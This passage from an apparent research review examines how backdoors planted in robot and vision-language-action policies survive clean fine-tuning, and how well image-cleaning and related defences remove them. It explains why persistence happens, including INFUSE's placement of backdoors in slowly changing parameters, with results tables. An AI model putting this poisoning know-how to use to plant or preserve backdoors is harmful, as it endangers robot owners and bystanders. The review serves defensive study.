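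Guo and colleagues count any failure as a success for the attacker, so all of these rates measure disruption. This can be misleading, because a policy may fail even more often without the trigger. In simulation, a policy with TrojanRobot failed in 24.5% of trials on the longest tasks with the trigger and 57.8% without it.

An unusual starting pose could also make an unpoisoned policy fail, and the main results don't test for this. Guo and colleagues partly address the problem in a separate experiment, in which they started the arm in a range of candidate poses and ranked them by how strongly the policy showed the planted behaviour. The trained pose ranked first in 97.3% of cases, so the policy was responding to that pose in particular rather than to any unusual one.

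The same pose may produce slightly different joint angle readings a month later or on another arm of the same model, because gears have some play, a loaded arm sags, and recalibration can move a joint's zero point. Guo and colleagues did not report how far the pose can differ from the trained one before the backdoor stops working.

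## Further training on clean real-world data

Owners usually fine-tune a downloaded policy, continuing its training on clean recordings from their own robot so that it adapts to their camera, workspace and tasks. In the published tests, this has seldom removed a backdoor completely, though some backdoors survive much better than others.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

A policy with a single planted weight shows the basic reason. Suppose its action is

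a = w·z + b·t,

where w·z is the ordinary response to the observation z, t is 1 if the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise, and b is the change that the attacker planted. Training on squared error changes b in proportion to the policy's error times t. In clean recordings t is always 0, so this signal never changes b, however long the training lasts. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, does shrink b, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 0.01, 5,000 steps shrink it by about 2.5%.

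In a real network, no weight serves the trigger alone. The layers that recognise a blue mug also recognise bowls and cans, so training on bowls and cans changes them too. One clean training step changes the backdoor's loss by roughly

−η (g_b · g_c),

where η is the learning rate and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the step weakens the backdoor. If they are perpendicular, it has almost no effect.

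Huang, Chen and colleagues measured these directions while planting a backdoor in a simulated robot arm. With ordinary mixed training, the clean-data and backdoor gradients opposed each other in 68% of cases, but on average only weakly, with a mean cosine of −0.10 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). With the team's training method, the mean cosine was slightly positive.

Further training is more likely to erase a backdoor when the new recordings differ a lot from the old ones, because the gradient on the clean data is then large and changes the weights more. It is also more likely to do so when the recordings contain objects that look like the trigger, such as blue mugs on the owner's workbench. Such objects can weaken a backdoor here just as they can in randomized scenery.

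Deliberately training on the trigger works very well. *TMT* describes a method that runs a simulated task in two copies of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy chooses actions from the trigger-free view, and a second copy learns to output those actions from both views. For three attacks, the success rate on the intended task with the trigger present rose from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%. But the defender has to know the trigger, and an owner who fine-tunes on ordinary recordings doesn't know it.

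### Clean fine-tuning in simulation

Huang, Chen and colleagues applied four treatments to their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT model and ran 500 simulated episodes per condition.

| Treatment | Proper task done, no trigger | Attacker's task done, with trigger | Attacker's rate divided by proper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 clean training steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
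| 5,000 clean training steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 92.4% | 75.2% | 0.81 |
| Slight blur | 91.0% | 72.6% | 0.80 |

The first 1,000 steps weakened the backdoor specifically, since target success fell by 9 points and clean success by less than one. Over the next 4,000 steps, both rates fell by about 4 points and their ratio barely changed. This later decline looks like a general loss of skill, which Huang, Chen and colleagues also suggest as a partial explanation. More of this training might therefore reduce clean success about as fast as it weakens the backdoor.

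This was a fairly easy test for the attacker. Planting the backdoor had taken 20,000 updates, four times as many as the longest fine-tuning run, and the policy stayed in the same simulated setting. Fine-tuning on real recordings from a new camera would probably change the weights more.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied an attacker who poisons a general-purpose model before releasing it and has no influence on what users do next. They first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks to measure how much each part changes. The vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs actions and the part that reads the arm's joint positions. Their attack, INFUSE, plants the backdoor only in the parts that change little.

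They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean simulated demonstrations. The table averages their results for OpenVLA over four sets of tasks.

| Where the attacker planted the backdoor | Proper task done, no trigger | Proper task done, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unpoisoned model) | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| Parts that change little (INFUSE) | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| The whole network | 92.2% | 53.3% |
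| Parts that change a lot | 85.3% | 82.9% |

After the same kind of fine-tuning, one backdoor was almost intact, while another, placed in the fast-changing parts of the model, had almost no effect. The location seems to matter a great deal, but these results were all measured after fine-tuning. The second backdoor may have been weak from the start, because the frozen vision layers might not have passed on much information about the trigger. INFUSE also relies on users fine-tuning in roughly the expected way. An owner who trains the vision layers heavily could change the parts that the attacker assumed would stay the same.

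*BadVLA* (2025), which describes an older attack, reports that its backdoor is robust to fine-tuning. But when Zhou, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a BadVLA model on clean data, the backdoor lost most, though not all, of its strength. The model then completed its proper tasks in 62.2% of episodes with the trigger and 87.1% without. The researchers argue that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, which would explain the conflicting results.

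### A small test on an industrial arm

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored policy for their screw-sorting task at three levels, labelled 2%, 4% and 8%, and ran five trials with the trigger at each level. The attack still worked in 4, 4 and 3 of the five trials, respectively.

The paper doesn't specify what the percentages refer to. If they are shares of the original 50 or so demonstrations, the largest run used about four clean recordings, far fewer than an owner would normally collect. The result would then show only that fine-tuning on very little clean data doesn't help, leaving open whether more data would.

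In all 15 trials, the arm also failed to sort the screws, including the four in which the attack did not succeed. Either the trigger still disturbed the policy without producing the full planted behaviour, or the fine-tuning had damaged the policy. Testing the fine-tuned policy without the trigger would have distinguished the two.

### Removing the trigger from the image

An owner can also clean the policy's camera images without changing the policy itself. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image belong to the task. Before the policy receives an image, their software finds regions outside those parts that attract the policy's attention and removes them. In five trials with the trigger, the arm completed its task every time. The attack also occurred in one of those trials, perhaps because the arm dropped a screw and then picked it up again.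 Cleaning slowed the arm only slightly. On a small onboard computer, it completed 29 task cycles in ten minutes, compared with 32 without cleaning.

Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, but the difference from none in 15 after fine-tuning is too large to be chance. The authors acknowledge that an attacker could avoid this defence by putting the trigger on a workpiece or on the arm itself, where the software doesn't alter the image, although the moving arm would often hide it. Cleaning images also can't stop a trigger that isn't in the image, such as an unusual starting pose. An object that the software removes from the image is still on the table, where the arm may hit it.

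Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested a similar defence, Bera, on real robots with 30 trials per task. Bera finds image regions whose internal features look unusual and attract strong attention in the network's deeper layers, then masks them and fills them in from their surroundings. The trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. The table averages the results over two models and four tasks.

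| Defence | Attack succeeded, with trigger | Proper task done, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 85% |
| Blur the image, then regenerate it (ZIP) | 63% | 66% |
| Estimate the trigger, then fine-tune against it (BTI-DBF) | 58% | 77% |
| Mask random regions and fill them in (DeDe) | 44% | 79% |
| Mask suspicious regions and fill them in (Bera) | 7% | 83% |

The fine-tuning defence is meant to provide an example of the trigger with the correct behaviour, which clean recordings lack. It still left more than half of the attacks working, probably because it estimated the trigger poorly. Bera was far better at stopping attacks, but on one of the two models the robot still completed its proper task in only 74% of triggered trials.

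A large checkerboard is also easy to defend against. When Li, Fu and colleagues instead used a red bottle cap, which is an ordinary thing to see near drinks cans, the attack succeeded more often despite the defence. This fits the limit that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe, which is that the more a trigger resembles the objects a robot works with, the harder it is to remove without also removing something the robot needs.

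### Compression and blur as substitutes for a real camera

Mild compression and blur reduced target success in the simulated tests by 11 to 14 points, about as much as 5,000 steps of clean training did. These effects are only a small part of what a real camera would do to the images, so the figures don't estimate a camera's full effect.

The blur spread each point over about two pixels, so the cup described earlier, which is 19 pixels wide in the policy's input, would keep its outline and colour. The motion blur in the earlier pinhole example would be about four pixels at this resolution, and only in the direction of the turn.

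Random noise seems to matter even less. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.08, the attack's score fell only from 95.3% to 91.5%. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.08 is about 20 of the 255 brightness levels, which makes the images much grainier than those from an ordinary camera in good light. Compressing the images to JPEG quality 20, which leaves obvious blocks, lowered the score to 87.5%.

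The changes described earlier, such as tinted light, glare and a shifted viewpoint, are the most likely to defeat a physical trigger. Compression and blur don't move the trigger or change its colour much, so a backdoor that passes compression and blur tests may still fail on a robot, although one that fails them is unlikely to work there. A better test would be to record the real object with the robot's own camera under several lamps and feed the recordings to the policy, which would take only an afternoon.

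### Simulated poison, real fine-tuning and a real trigger

The most important case for anyone who uses a public simulator or model is one in which someone poisons a policy in simulation, the owner fine-tunes it on clean real recordings, and the robot then encounters the real trigger object. The wheeled-robot studies did not report fine-tuning on clean real recordings, and the arm studies that used real poisoned demonstrations did not poison the policy in simulation.

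*Inject Once Survive Later* comes closest to testing whether a backdoor survives this training on a physical robot. One experiment poisoned the SpatialVLA model in simulation, then fine-tuned it on the Bridge dataset of recordings from real robot arms. In a simulator, the fine-tuned model completed its proper tasks in 41% of episodes without the trigger and in fewer than 1% with it. The backdoor therefore survived fine-tuning on real images, but the test still used a simulated trigger.

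*Inject Once Survive Later* also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real Franka arm, with everyday objects as triggers. The arm had to knock an object over, cover one with a towel or put one in a box. According to the project page, these tests followed fine-tuning on clean data.

| Policy on the Franka arm | Proper task done, no trigger | Proper task done, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 29.3% | 29.0% |
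| BadVLA | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| INFUSE | 28.3% | 5.3% |

Unlike most hardware studies, this one includes a test of an unpoisoned policy with the trigger object, which made practically no difference to that policy. The drop from 28.3% to 5.3% is therefore good evidence that a backdoor survived fine-tuning and that a real object could trigger it.

The paper's headline figure of 79.8% is not a share of trials. It comes from the formula

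(1 − S₁/C₁) × (S₀/C₀),

where S is the poisoned policy's success rate, C is the unpoisoned policy's, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger. Because the arm rarely succeeded anyway, a fall of 23 points produces a score near 80%. The formula can also give credit for no effect at all. On one set of simulated tasks, a poisoned model did slightly better with the trigger than without it, 77.5% against 76.0%, and still scored 15.3%, because fine-tuning had left it worse than the unpoisoned model. *TrustVLA* (2026), a paper on defences, uses a measure that compares a poisoned policy only with itself. By that measure the simulated model would score zero and INFUSE on the Franka arm about 81%.

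It is less clear whether the Franka test includes all three steps. Zhou, Wei and colleagues describe making poisoned demonstrations by adding objects to simulated scenes, and they call the Franka result a successful sim-to-real transfer. This suggests the arm's model learned its backdoor in simulation, but they don't state this outright in the main text. The attacker in this test also controlled the training of the whole base model and only had to make the arm fail. An attacker who could supply only a simulator or a few demonstrations, or who wanted the arm to complete a chosen task, might be much less successful.

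Fine-tuning might even help the more ambitious attacker. Liao and colleagues thought their lane attack weakened partly because they had not retrained the detector on images from the real setting. Clean real recordings could similarly help a policy recognise objects through the owner's camera, and they would teach a simulator-trained arm to grasp properly, which the attacker's task also requires. Fine-tuning could weaken the association with the trigger while improving the skills the attack depends on.

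Rathbun and colleagues' junction task would be a good test of both effects. A team could test the poisoned policy with the simulated cross and the real foam one, fine-tune it on real crossings recorded without the cross, and then repeat the tests. If the simulated cross no longer triggered the backdoor, fine-tuning would have erased it. If only the real cross stopped working, the backdoor would still be in the network, and a foam cross of a slightly different size might trigger it.
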